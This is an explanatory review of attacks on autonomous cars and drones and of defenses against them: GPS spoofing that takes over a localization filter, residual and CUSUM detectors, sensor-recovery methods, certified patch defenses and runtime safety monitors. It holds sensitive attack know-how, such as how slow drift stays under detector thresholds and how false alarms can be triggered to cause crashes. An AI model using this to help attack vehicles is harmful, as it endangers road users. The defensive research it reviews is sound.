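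The team traced these cases to moments when the LiDAR matching result and the filter's own estimate were both uncertain. When its estimate is more uncertain, the filter gives new readings more weight and accepts larger residuals. If the prediction's typical error in the earlier example doubles to 0.68 meters, the gain rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chi-square limit rises from 1.5 to 1.9 meters. The largest shift that can pass in one update then triples, from 0.3 to more than 0.9 meters.

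Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct LiDAR positions have large residuals, so the chi-square test rejects them as outliers and only the forged source is left. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They found moderate correlations (0.42 and 0.44) between the effect and the two kinds of uncertainty.

An attacker following the car can't see when the filter is uncertain, but can watch how the car reacts to small offsets. The team tested an attack using this approach on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a public dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, it shifted the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These shifts took about 30 seconds on average. On the Apollo recording, random offsets shifted the estimate far enough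 to put the car off the road in only 3.7% of attempts and in the oncoming lane in only 0.2%.

The high success rates depend on choosing the best attack settings for each recording after the fact. With settings chosen from other drives, success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. Other test conditions made the attack harder. The public recordings lacked the map that LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions, and they picked local drives on which the filter was most certain.

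The researchers changed the satellite positions in recorded data rather than spoofing a real car, and they assumed that the attacker could track the victim to within a few centimeters. When they tripled the expected errors, the attack's success rates on the Apollo recording fell to 84% and 74%. In a simulator with all of Apollo running, the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The attack defeated two other fusion filters in every attempt, but these were so unstable that random offsets usually defeated them too.

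Shen and colleagues discuss several remedies for spoofing. A receiver can look for unusual signal strength or an unusual direction of arrival, but advanced spoofers can get around some of these checks. Authenticated satellite signals would prevent direct forgery but not the replay of genuine signals, and they would require changes to satellites and receivers. More certain LiDAR matching would remove many of the opportunities for attack, but the team saw no quick way to achieve it. Their most practical suggestion was to check the estimated position against lane lines detected by a camera.

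### Predicting motion from the control commands

A motion model can also use the commands the software sends to the motors. If a drone speeds up its rear rotors, it should tilt and move forward, so a position reading that shows it drifting backward conflicts with the model. Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for a relationship that physical laws always impose on a system. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018), by Choi and colleagues, builds such a motion model from a vehicle's physical properties, its control program and the laws of motion. In tests on eleven drones and ground robots, it detected forged sensor readings, forged motor signals and altered control settings.

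Choi and colleagues used linear equations, which describe a tilting drone only roughly. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with the twelve standard nonlinear equations for a four-rotor drone. Test flights supply the values that differ between drones, such as mass and rotor thrust. For ground vehicles, SAVIOR uses the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel and predicts its path from speed and steering angle. SAVIOR makes its predictions with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, and tests each sensor's residuals with a separate CUSUM.

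On the drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks that added a fixed error to a sensor, with a false positive rate below 2%. The SAVIOR team's reimplementation of the method of Choi and colleagues had a false positive rate of about 40% when it caught nearly all of these attacks. That method averaged squared residuals over three-second windows and reset to zero after each one, so a weak attack could be split between two windows. SAVIOR changed both the motion model and the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

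SAVIOR raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after one forged satellite position began to drift. On a small car that followed a line with a camera, it detected a false image that moved the line by half a meter in 0.1 seconds. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processor time.

In simulations, gusts of wind pushed the drone in ways that the rotor commands did not explain, so SAVIOR raised false alarms. Adding a wind sensor prevented them, but an attacker might be able to forge that sensor's readings too.

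### Threshold, delay and hidden deviation

Quinonez and colleagues also tested attacks that kept the test score just below the alarm level. One falsified the drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. The drone crashed with the earlier detector, but with SAVIOR it lost a little height and recovered when the attack ended. Neither detector raised an alarm, so a detection rate can't measure this difference. The team therefore measured the largest deviation an attack could cause in 35 seconds against the average time between false alarms, and SAVIOR allowed much smaller deviations.

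A CUSUM's settings determine how much can stay hidden. Over any number of updates, the residuals can add up to

*threshold + number of updates × allowance*

without causing an alarm. The possible shift in the estimate is this total multiplied by the gain. With the settings from the drift example, 60 updates allow 0.2 × (2 + 60 × 1) = 12.4 meters. Halving the threshold reduces this by only 0.2 meters, while lowering the allowance from 1 meter to 0.8 reduces it by 2.4 meters.

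The threshold mainly affects the delay. When the offset is larger than the allowance, the number of updates before an alarm is roughly

*threshold / (offset − allowance)*

so halving the threshold cuts the delay for a 1.4-meter offset from six updates to three. Lowering either setting causes more false alarms. If a designer lowers the allowance to limit slow drifts and raises the threshold to compensate, the test takes longer to react to many larger errors. A more accurate motion model makes normal residuals smaller, so the designer can lower both settings without adding false alarms.

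Slow drift remains the main weakness of these tests. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors for drones detect sudden jumps well but miss a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the estimated state. In *Shared Reality*, Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021) showed that SAVIOR has the same weakness. They fed a small car a recording in which the line on the road and the vehicle ahead moved gradually to the left. The car turned to follow them, and SAVIOR did not detect the attack.

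A trained classifier may make better use of the residuals than a running sum does. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) compared several detectors on drones. CUSUM scored between 0.58 and 0.76 on the study's measures, where 1 is perfect. A support vector machine, a simple trained classifier, scored between 0.69 and 0.88 using residuals as its input, which still leaves many errors.

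### Lane lines as a fixed reference

SAVIOR did much worse on full-size cars than on drones. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested it against the take-over attack on recorded drives and found it only slightly better than guessing. On one drive with many bends, the bicycle model's predictions were off by more than a meter on average within one second. Some drone tests had used deviations of around 50 meters, but a car can leave a narrow lane by moving less than half a meter.

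The team instead used lane lines, as suggested earlier. A neural network measures how far the car is from the center of its lane, and the software calculates the same distance from the car's estimated position and a map. A CUSUM then tests the difference between the two distances, with an allowance of 0.6 meters and a threshold of 0.1. In normal driving, the distances always differed by less than 0.6 meters.

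This check can stop a drift that a test against the filter's own prediction would miss. The prediction moves with the forged position, so testing against it limits only how fast the error grows. Testing against the painted lines limits the total error because the lines don't move. If the lane measurement is accurate, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.7 meters for one reading and up to 0.6 meters after that, however long the attack lasts.

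The check caught the attack in all 562 test cases with no false alarms. On average, the position estimate was off by less than half a meter when the alarm came. The researchers chose the settings using these same cases, so the results from a separate night drive are useful. There, the check caught all 98 simulated attacks, again with no false alarms. But the drive was only 25 kilometers long, so at the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about one false alarm every 8 kilometers.

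The lane measurement also has errors. If an attack coincided with an average error in the same direction, the hidden deviation could reach 0.99 meters, and with a rare large error it could reach 1.29 meters. The researchers consider this acceptable because a vehicle would have to deviate 1.3 meters to run off the local roads in their data. On the narrower roads assumed in the 2020 study, a deviation of 0.9 meters was enough to run off the road.

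The check needs visible lane lines, so Shen and colleagues switched it off at intersections. That would rarely have helped the attacker, because only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal where there were no lines. They also tested an existing attack on the lane detector, but not one that misled the lane detector and the localization system at the same time.

### Tests on physical vehicles

The 2023 team also tried the lane check on a full-size driverless test vehicle in a parking lot. Without the check, the vehicle moved more than 2 meters sideways and the researchers had to stop it by remote control. With the check, it stopped close to the center of the lane in each of three runs at two speeds, neither above 15 km/h. The researchers added the position error in software, and the lane positions came from a map and the unaltered position estimate instead of a camera. The experiment shows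 that the alarm and the stopping maneuver work on a real vehicle but doesn't test the learned lane detector.

The *Shared Reality* experiments used two small cars, one following the other. The rear car measured its distance and sideways offset from the front car with both a camera and a LiDAR, and a CUSUM added up the differences between the two sensors' measurements. If the camera image slowly drifts, its measurements increasingly disagree with the LiDAR's, even if each sensor's data passes SAVIOR's check. Quinonez and colleagues acknowledge that this method fails if an attacker coordinates the errors in both sensors.

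More recent tests on real hardware have mostly addressed other problems. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) combined a mathematical model of a vehicle's normal behavior with machine learning and tested the combination on the QCar, a research vehicle. They report that their methods detected a blinded depth camera and altered perception software. Blinding is a sudden failure, so the result gives little indication of how the model would handle a slow position drift.

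*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes flights of a real drone with one of its two sensor units under attack. The system kept the drone out of unsafe areas by restricting its movements, so it did not have to detect every false reading.

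## What the system can do after an alarm

A drone whose rotation sensors start giving false readings can flip over and crash almost at once, so the software has to respond to an alarm while the vehicle is still moving. It can replace the suspect reading with a prediction, or remove the suspect part of the input and process the rest again. It can also leave the error uncorrected and change what the vehicle does, for instance by braking.

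### Replacing a sensor with a prediction

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, gave each physical sensor on a drone or rover a "software sensor" as a backup. They fitted a motion model to logs of normal operation. The model takes the vehicle's target, such as a height to hold, and calculates how the vehicle's position, speed and orientation should change. Formulas then convert these predictions into the readings the sensors should give. For example, they convert the predicted altitude into a predicted air pressure for the barometer.

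In normal operation, the software adds up the difference between each physical sensor and its software backup over a short window, 0.575 seconds on one drone. At the start of each window, it resets the prediction to the measured value so small errors in the model can't build up. It also uses the average error from one window to estimate the effect of wind in the next. If the total difference exceeds a threshold, the control program switches to the software backup, and it switches back once the two have agreed for long enough.

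The team tested six vehicles, two of them physical, using code in the firmware to falsify sensor readings. A hovering drone turned over and crashed when they falsified the readings from all three gyroscopes, which measure rotation. When the software sensors were running, the drone wobbled but held its position. In another flight, they shifted the drone's satellite position reading by 20 meters, and it still flew its square route with little deviation.

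### How long the prediction lasts

After the switch, the software can no longer reset the prediction, because the only measurement it could use is the suspect one. Suppose the software believes a hovering drone is level when it is actually tilted by 1°. The tilt accelerates the drone sideways at about 0.17 meters per second squared, and the distance it drifts grows with the square of the time. Without air resistance or a correction from another sensor, it would drift this far:

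| Time since the switch | Sideways drift |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.09 m |
| 3 seconds | 0.8 m |
| 10 seconds | 8.6 m |
| 30 seconds | 77 m |

In simulations with light or moderate wind, the drone stayed stable on software sensors for at least 10 seconds. Winds above 20 miles an hour shortened this considerably. With all the gyroscopes under attack, the drone stayed stable for only about 3 seconds. The team extended that time by estimating the drone's orientation from its accelerometer and compass, which works only if the attacker leaves those two sensors alone.

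Choi and colleagues intended the prediction only to cover the time until an emergency landing or a human takeover. They cite studies in which people needed 3 to 7 seconds to take back control of a highly automated vehicle, so ten seconds is enough for a takeover, but three may not be.

The prediction also needs a correct starting point. In one test, a small error in the satellite position pushed a rover gradually to the right without triggering the alarm. The rover then made a sharp turn that the attacker had not anticipated, and the difference exceeded the threshold. The software sensor stopped further drift but could not undo the earlier drift.

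### Keeping the sensors that still work

Some later methods respond to any alarm by ignoring every sensor and predicting the vehicle's motion from stored data. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, showed that this can send a drone off course. They falsified the drone's satellite position and accelerometer readings while it was climbing to 10 meters. The recovery software ignored the working altitude sensor too, and the drone climbed to 18 meters. After a second attack during the descent, it landed 15 meters from its destination.

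Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are under attack and predicts only the values those sensors would have supplied. It records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and starts from the state stored in the previous one. The team chose windows longer than the time a slow attack on satellite positioning could stay undetected in their tests. In a flight much like the one above, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 meters of its path during the first attack and landed it at the destination.

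The team also compared four methods in simulation. PID-Piper, an earlier system, uses a learned controller to calculate motor commands that should remain reliable under attack. A mission succeeded if the vehicle came within 10 meters of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors: success | PID-Piper: success | Ignore all sensors: success (delay) | DeLorean: success (delay) |
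|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% (14.5%) | 100% (2.4%) |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% (14.7%) | 100% (3.7%) |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% (14.5%) | 100% (7.8%) |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% (12.4%) | 88% (10.3%) |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% (12.6%) | 82% (12.6%) |

The last two methods give the same result when all five sensor types are under attack, because DeLorean then has no working sensor to keep. Software sensors scored low partly because this comparison used a harder test. It required the vehicle to finish its mission, while Choi and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle stayed close to its expected path for a limited time. The attacks reached only 200 meters, so a vehicle that kept moving would eventually get out of range. A longer attack would give the predictions more time to drift.

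False alarms can also trigger needless recoveries, which delay missions. In 20 simulated flights per method, with moderate wind and no attack, the detectors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of flights. Simpler methods of identifying the faulty sensor started a recovery after every false alarm, which delayed missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean rejected most of the false alarms, and its needless recoveries caused a delay of about 1%. With so few flights, however, this difference comes from three or four unnecessary recoveries with the simpler methods and one with DeLorean.

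### Recovery without collisions

The DeLorean experiments had no obstacles. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024), which shares two authors with the DeLorean paper, added obstacles and limits on altitude and on where the vehicle could go. Under these conditions, five earlier recovery methods, including software sensors, PID-Piper and DeLorean, succeeded in only 37.5% to 46% of missions with one sensor under attack. For each method, more than four fifths of the failed recoveries ended in a collision.

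A recovery can avoid a crash and still be dangerous. In one flight, a drone was supposed to stay above 25 meters, but false gyroscope readings sent it into a dive. An older recovery controller stopped the dive at 15 meters but then kept the drone at that height, where it could have hit a building or a tree.

SpecGuard uses a controller trained by trial and error in simulation and rewarded for how well it keeps the vehicle within each limit. Like DeLorean, it also reconstructs the vehicle's state from past data to reduce the errors that reach the controller. It recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of missions and had no collisions, although it still broke at least one limit in 13.5%. When the reconstruction was used with the vehicle's normal controller instead, the success rate fell to 45.8% because that controller overreacted to the remaining errors.

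SpecGuard broke a limit in 24% of missions when an attack falsified the satellite position and gyroscope readings together. In 20 missions on each of two physical vehicles, it succeeded at least 90% of the time and never crashed. These results are encouraging, but SpecGuard is a learned controller, so it offers no guarantee in situations unlike its training.

The system can also avoid the time limit by replacing the false reading with an independent measurement instead of a prediction. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates forged satellite signals that shift a whole group of drones together. Some of the drones have another absolute position reference, called an anchor, and the rest work out their positions from their distances to other drones. Drones with anchors recovered their positions to within 0.45 meters and the others to within 0.56 meters, however fast the forged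 position drifted.

The anchors then become the target. When all of them drifted in the same direction as the forged signal, a simple test detected only 12% of attacks. Comparing the readings with an earlier clean period raised the detection rate to 97%.

### Covering part of an image and reading it again

A motion model can't predict the meaning of an unfamiliar road sign. But if someone has put a small adversarial patch on the sign, the rest of the image may still be enough to classify it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a way to do this when the patch's location is unknown. The method works with any image classifier and requires only an upper estimate of the patch's size.

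The software covers one square area of the image at a time, using enough overlapping masks that at least one must hide the whole patch. Along each side of the image, the sizes are:

*step between masks = (image width − patch width + 1) / number of masks, rounded up*

*mask width = patch width + step − 1*

For an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide and six masks in each direction, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks covers about 8% of the image, while the patch covers 2%.

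Suppose a patch makes the classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The software classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. Most of the labels are "speed limit", but one is "stop" because the mask hides the patch, and another is "yield" because the mask hides half of the patch and the classifier makes a different error. If all 36 labels had been the same, the software would have accepted that label and finished.

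Because the answers disagree, the software tests each minority answer with a second round of masks. It keeps the mask that produced "stop" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 answers are "stop", and the software outputs that label. When it tests "yield" the same way, one of the second masks hides the patch and the answer changes to "stop". The answers disagree, so the software rejects "yield". If no minority answer passes, it outputs the majority answer.

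### Why masking can guarantee the label

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly, before an attacker adds a patch, under every possible pair of masks. The patch can then contain anything and be anywhere, as long as it fits under a mask:

- A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and produces the correct label.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and changes the answer.
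- A correct minority answer from a mask that hides the patch always passes, because every added mask leaves the classifier with a clean image.

A wrong majority can't win by default either, because the correct answer would then be in the minority and would pass the second round. The proof covers attackers who know the algorithm and the classifier in full, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks were, unlike the results for defenses that compare models.

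Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the guarantee holds. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version correctly classified 83.9% of clean images, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without masking. Its certified accuracy depended on the size of the patch:

| Share of the image covered by the patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
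| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

With only ten classes, certified accuracy against a 2% patch rose to 96.4%. Road signs may be closer to that case, since there are far fewer than 1,000 kinds. But a sign often occupies a small part of the image, so a mask could hide all of it.

The guarantee fails if the patch is larger or there are more patches than expected. The method can allow for two patches, but on a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Checking the guarantee also requires the true label, which a car doesn't have, so it can't determine whether a given image is among the 62.1%.

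Masking is also slow. The best version took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 meters. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds but had a certified accuracy of only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel on several processors, or checking only some of the frames in a video.

### Certified results for detectors and several sensors

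PatchCleanser gives one label for a whole image, but driving requires identifying and locating the objects around the car. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-round method to images with several labels. This could certify that a scene contains a pedestrian, but not where the pedestrian is. ObjectSeeker is a certified defense against patches that hide objects from object detectors.

Other recent work tries to extend the guarantees to more images. *CertMask* (2025) looks for the best possible arrangement of masks, while *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already carry a patch when the system receives them, as happens on the road. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees an alarm instead of a correct label and can do so even for some images that the classifier gets wrong without a patch.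 A guaranteed alarm is easier to achieve than a guaranteed label, but the car still has to decide how to respond.

Even when a defense finds and covers an adversarial patch, the detector may still miss the person the patch hid. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defenses on 11 detectors and found that those best at locating a patch were not always the best at restoring detection of the person.

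*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) presents a method for locating a camera from a single image of a target of known shape. The method calculates bounds that provably contain the camera's position and orientation, and the paper tests it on synthetic and real images. A vehicle that no longer trusts satellite positioning could use these bounds, but only where it can see a suitable target.

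Results for systems that combine several sensors are less advanced. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the robustness of five fusion designs but does not certify any of them. Moderate changes to the camera image severely reduced their performance. Radar errors had less effect because the designs relied mainly on the camera and filtered out unreliable radar points. The study recommends that fusion software estimate each sensor's reliability and reduce the influence of any that becomes unreliable. This resembles PatchCleanser's approach, applied to a whole sensor instead of a patch, but it has no proof of robustness.

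### Braking now or checking first

At 15 meters per second (54 km/h), a car travels 7.5 meters in half a second. Braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, it needs 16 meters to stop. If a pedestrian is 20 meters ahead when the alarm comes, a car that brakes at once stops 4 meters short, but one that first takes half a second for another check hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h.

A needless emergency stop can cause a crash too. Suppose another car is following 15 meters behind at the same speed, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 37 km/h. Whether to brake therefore depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how bad each mistake would be:

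*brake if (probability that the danger is real × harm from not braking) > (probability that it is false × harm from braking)*

If failing to brake would be 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the danger is at least 1% likely. With another car close behind, the ratio might be 10 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 9%.

The car can also slow down gently while it checks. If it brakes at 2 meters per second squared for one second and then brakes hard, it stops in 26 meters, compared with 31 if it keeps its speed for that second. If the alarm is false, the car has lost 2 meters per second of speed, and the one behind it is only a meter closer.

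Handing over to a human takes 3 to 7 seconds. At 15 meters per second, the car travels 45 to 105 meters in that time, and the software has to keep it safe throughout. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its last resort is to stop, either in its lane or at the side of the road. Stopping in the lane requires little knowledge of the surroundings but blocks traffic. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to drive to the roadside and know that the way is clear.

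### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, showed the danger of moving again after stopping. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 6 meters at up to 7 miles an hour.

In its recall filing the following month, Cruise told US regulators that the software had detected the collision but mistaken it for a side impact. The software therefore tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, and the maneuver caused further injury.

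Pulling over is reasonable after a light scrape from another car, but much less so when the software might be wrong about what the car hit. Staying in its lane after a harmless side collision would have held up traffic and perhaps risked a low-speed crash from behind, while moving with a person underneath could kill them. The braking rule above therefore favors staying still even if the chance of a trapped person is small.

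A history check might also have helped with that decision. If the software detects a person in front of the car just before an impact and can't find them afterward, they may be under the car. The software should then require positive evidence that the space under the car is clear before the car moves. An empty list of detected objects is not enough, because the sensors may not cover that space.

### Attacks that aim at the fallback

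If a car stops whenever a check raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering the alarm, without making the perception model accept anything false. Xiang and colleagues make this objection to defenses that only raise an alarm. A patch can trigger the alarm every time, so the classifier never gives an answer. Certifying the alarm doesn't prevent this, because the check is working as designed.

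On a road, one conspicuous patch could stop every car that runs the check. An attacker who waits until another vehicle is close behind could use a false alarm to cause the rear-end crash described above. Making a drone land after an alarm may also be what the attacker wants. Dash and colleagues note in both the DeLorean and SpecGuard papers that the drone may come down in a dangerous place or be captured by the attacker.

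The methods that correct errors have similar weaknesses. An attacker can keep falsifying a sensor until the prediction that replaced it has drifted too far. If the software returns to the physical sensor after a quiet period, the attacker can pause and start again. An attacker can also corrupt the stored data that recovery depends on. When the DeLorean team tried this with a slowly growing error, the attack went undetected long enough to corrupt the stored data, but the position was off by only 3.3 meters and the drone still recovered.

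With PatchCleanser, an attacker can cause delay even when the label is certified. Each minority answer in the first round can require up to 36 more classifications. A patch that produces ten minority answers could increase the work from 36 classifications to almost 400, and the correct label might arrive too late to use. Xiang and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this growth but is less accurate on clean images.

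Requiring a second, independent check before the most disruptive responses makes them harder to trigger, as DeLorean's diagnosis did when wind caused false alarms. But the extra check takes time and gives an attacker another target. Gentle braking is a better first response because it does little harm even if someone triggers it repeatedly. Before relying on a harsher response, a developer should work out what would happen if an attacker triggered it at the worst moment, such as an emergency stop in front of a truck or a drone landing over a crowd.

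## Checking the proposed action instead of the scene

A driverless car can misread much of its surroundings and still drive safely down an empty lane, for example if it labels a parked van as a truck or misses a bench on the sidewalk. Some checks therefore ignore most of the scene and test only the action the software proposes, such as continuing at 15 meters per second. A check of this kind can stop the car unless it receives evidence that the road ahead is clear, whereas most of the checks described so far let the car continue unless they find an error.

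### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture runs two controllers in parallel. One is designed for high performance and may use neural networks or other software that is hard to verify. The other is simple and built with conservative methods. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain that the designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller operates inside this region, and the simple one takes over at its edge. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

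For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge of the recovery region is the stopping distance:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)*

A car traveling at 15 meters per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 meters per second squared, needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 meters to stop. If the complex controller is still driving the car toward the obstacle at that distance, the simple controller brakes and the car stops in time.

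If the detector misses the obstacle, neither controller receives a distance to it, so the simple controller never takes over. Even if the simple controller has no bugs, it relies on the same detector output as the controller it supervises.

The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for a safety guarantee to hold. In Simplex, it includes the perception software, which is the hardest part of the car to verify. Nobody can state exactly which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, so there is no specification to verify a detector against. Jackson and colleagues add that the proof tools of 2021 could not handle networks as large as those used for perception. Better tools could remove that size limit, but the specification would still be missing.

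Road testing is a slow substitute. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. Waymo is now approaching that distance, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026. But it keeps retraining its models, and every change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current version.

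### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

An obvious remedy is to give the safety controller its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues considered this and rejected it. They argue that a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system's outputs while it runs and can block or replace them, needs three properties:

- It is verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
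- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions instead of only making them less severe.

A monitor can be verifiable and sensitive if it never lets the car move, or verifiable and tolerant if it never intervenes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, uses the car's full perception system, so it can be both sensitive and tolerant but is hard to verify.

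Tolerance affects more than comfort, because hard braking can injure people. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes injury records that TechCrunch examined. A contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop, and in at least two other cases a car braked for no clear reason. The article does not link any of these stops to a safety monitor, and Waymo notes that its test drivers have covered tens of millions of miles.

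Snow shows why the three properties conflict. Flakes near the car reflect laser pulses, so a simple monitor might brake only when more than a certain share of the LiDAR points are too close. Suppose snow accounts for 12% of the points and a motorcycle would block 8% of the pulses. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor misses the motorcycle on a clear day and brakes for snow on an empty road. A lower threshold would cause more needless stops, and a higher one would miss larger obstacles. The monitor could filter out the snow first, but the filter would then be part of the trusted base and need verifying too.

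Jackson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with thresholds of 10% and 90%, and write that the higher one would cause needless braking in snow. This seems backwards, since a monitor that required 90% of the points before reacting would ignore snow and nearly every real obstacle. The conflict doesn't depend on those figures, though.

### A simple detector that engineers can analyze

The argument is not a proof, and in *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the approach that Jackson and colleagues had rejected. They narrowed the perception task, because software can avoid a collision if it knows an object's distance and the stretch of road it blocks, even without the object's label or full shape. They also reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each one the vehicle's software had either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

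Bansal and colleagues' monitor uses a LiDAR algorithm with no learned parts. It works upward through each column of points and measures the slope from one point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats that point and those above it as part of an obstacle. The researchers prove that, on flat ground and without measurement noise, the algorithm detects every upright obstacle tall enough for two neighboring beams to hit it. They then extend the analysis to sloped ground and noisy measurements.

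In one example, the LiDAR has 64 beams covering 20° vertically. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be about 15 centimeters apart at the stopping distance of 26 meters, so the algorithm would detect anything there taller than about 30 centimeters. The algorithm takes only 40 milliseconds on one core of a small processor.

The proof assumes that every pulse returns from the first solid surface it meets, which fog, dust and rain can prevent. By the team's rule of thumb, haze reduces a LiDAR's range by a factor of 10, such as from 75 meters to 7.5. With the delay and braking above, a car that must stop within 7.5 meters can't drive faster than about 25 km/h. The monitor is verifiable but loses tolerance in bad weather, which supports Jackson and colleagues' argument. Bansal and colleagues also exclude LiDAR spoofing from their guarantee.

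### A certificate made of LiDAR readings

Jackson and colleagues' own design, certified control, leaves all interpretation of the scene to the main system and has the monitor check the evidence. Finding good evidence can take sophisticated software, but checking it is much simpler, just as a completed crossword is easier to check than to solve. For a car that proposes to continue ahead, the process has five steps:

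1. The LiDAR attaches a cryptographic signature to each reading, so the monitor can detect any later change.
2. The main system identifies snowflakes by looking for points with unusually few neighbors, and sets those points aside.
3. From the remaining readings, it selects a set that covers the lane ahead and arranges them in rows. It sends them to the monitor along with the proposed action and the stopping distance. This package is the certificate.
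4. The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the stopping distance, that the readings span the lane from side to side and top to bottom, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
5. If the certificate passes, the car continues. If not, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one, such as braking.

The check works because a pulse that returns from 40 meters away must have crossed the first 26.25 meters without hitting anything. To measure the gaps between pulses, the monitor calculates where each one crossed an imaginary wall at the stopping distance. For example, a pulse that hit something 52.5 meters ahead and 2 meters to the left crossed the wall 1 meter to the left. If the crossings are never more than 20 centimeters apart horizontally and 30 vertically, an obstacle larger than that in both directions would have blocked at least one pulse. With rows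 25 centimeters apart and 5 centimeters of leeway within each row, covering a wall 3.6 meters wide and 2 meters high takes about 170 readings.

A mistake in the snow filter can't hide a large obstacle. If the filter discards a pedestrian's points as snow, the main system has no readings from behind the pedestrian to fill the gap, so the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor should also reject the certificate when the obstacle is the altered traffic cone that both the camera and LiDAR detectors missed, because the check doesn't depend on recognizing the object.

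The design protects less against phantoms. If the main system treats a phantom car as real and brakes for it, the monitor has no reason to intervene. But if the main system flags the car as a possible phantom, it can leave out the forged points and show that other pulses passed straight through the car's apparent position.

### The race-car trial

The team tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled race car with a 16-line LiDAR. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. With suitable filter settings, the main system left the confetti out of the certificate, and the monitor let the car continue when the lane was clear. The team then changed the filter so that it also discarded points from plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The missing points left gaps that were too wide, so the monitor blocked the car.

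The trial shows that one small monitor can ignore snow and still catch an obstacle that the main system has dropped. But Jackson and colleagues report no error rates or number of runs, and confetti is a milder test than a blizzard, which could leave too few distant readings for any certificate. The car also couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always used the stopping distance for the car's top speed.

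The monitor took 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates took 2,162, almost 70 times as many. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because two general-purpose libraries account for all but 98 of those lines. However, the perception software in a real car is far larger, and the monitor would not have to grow with it.

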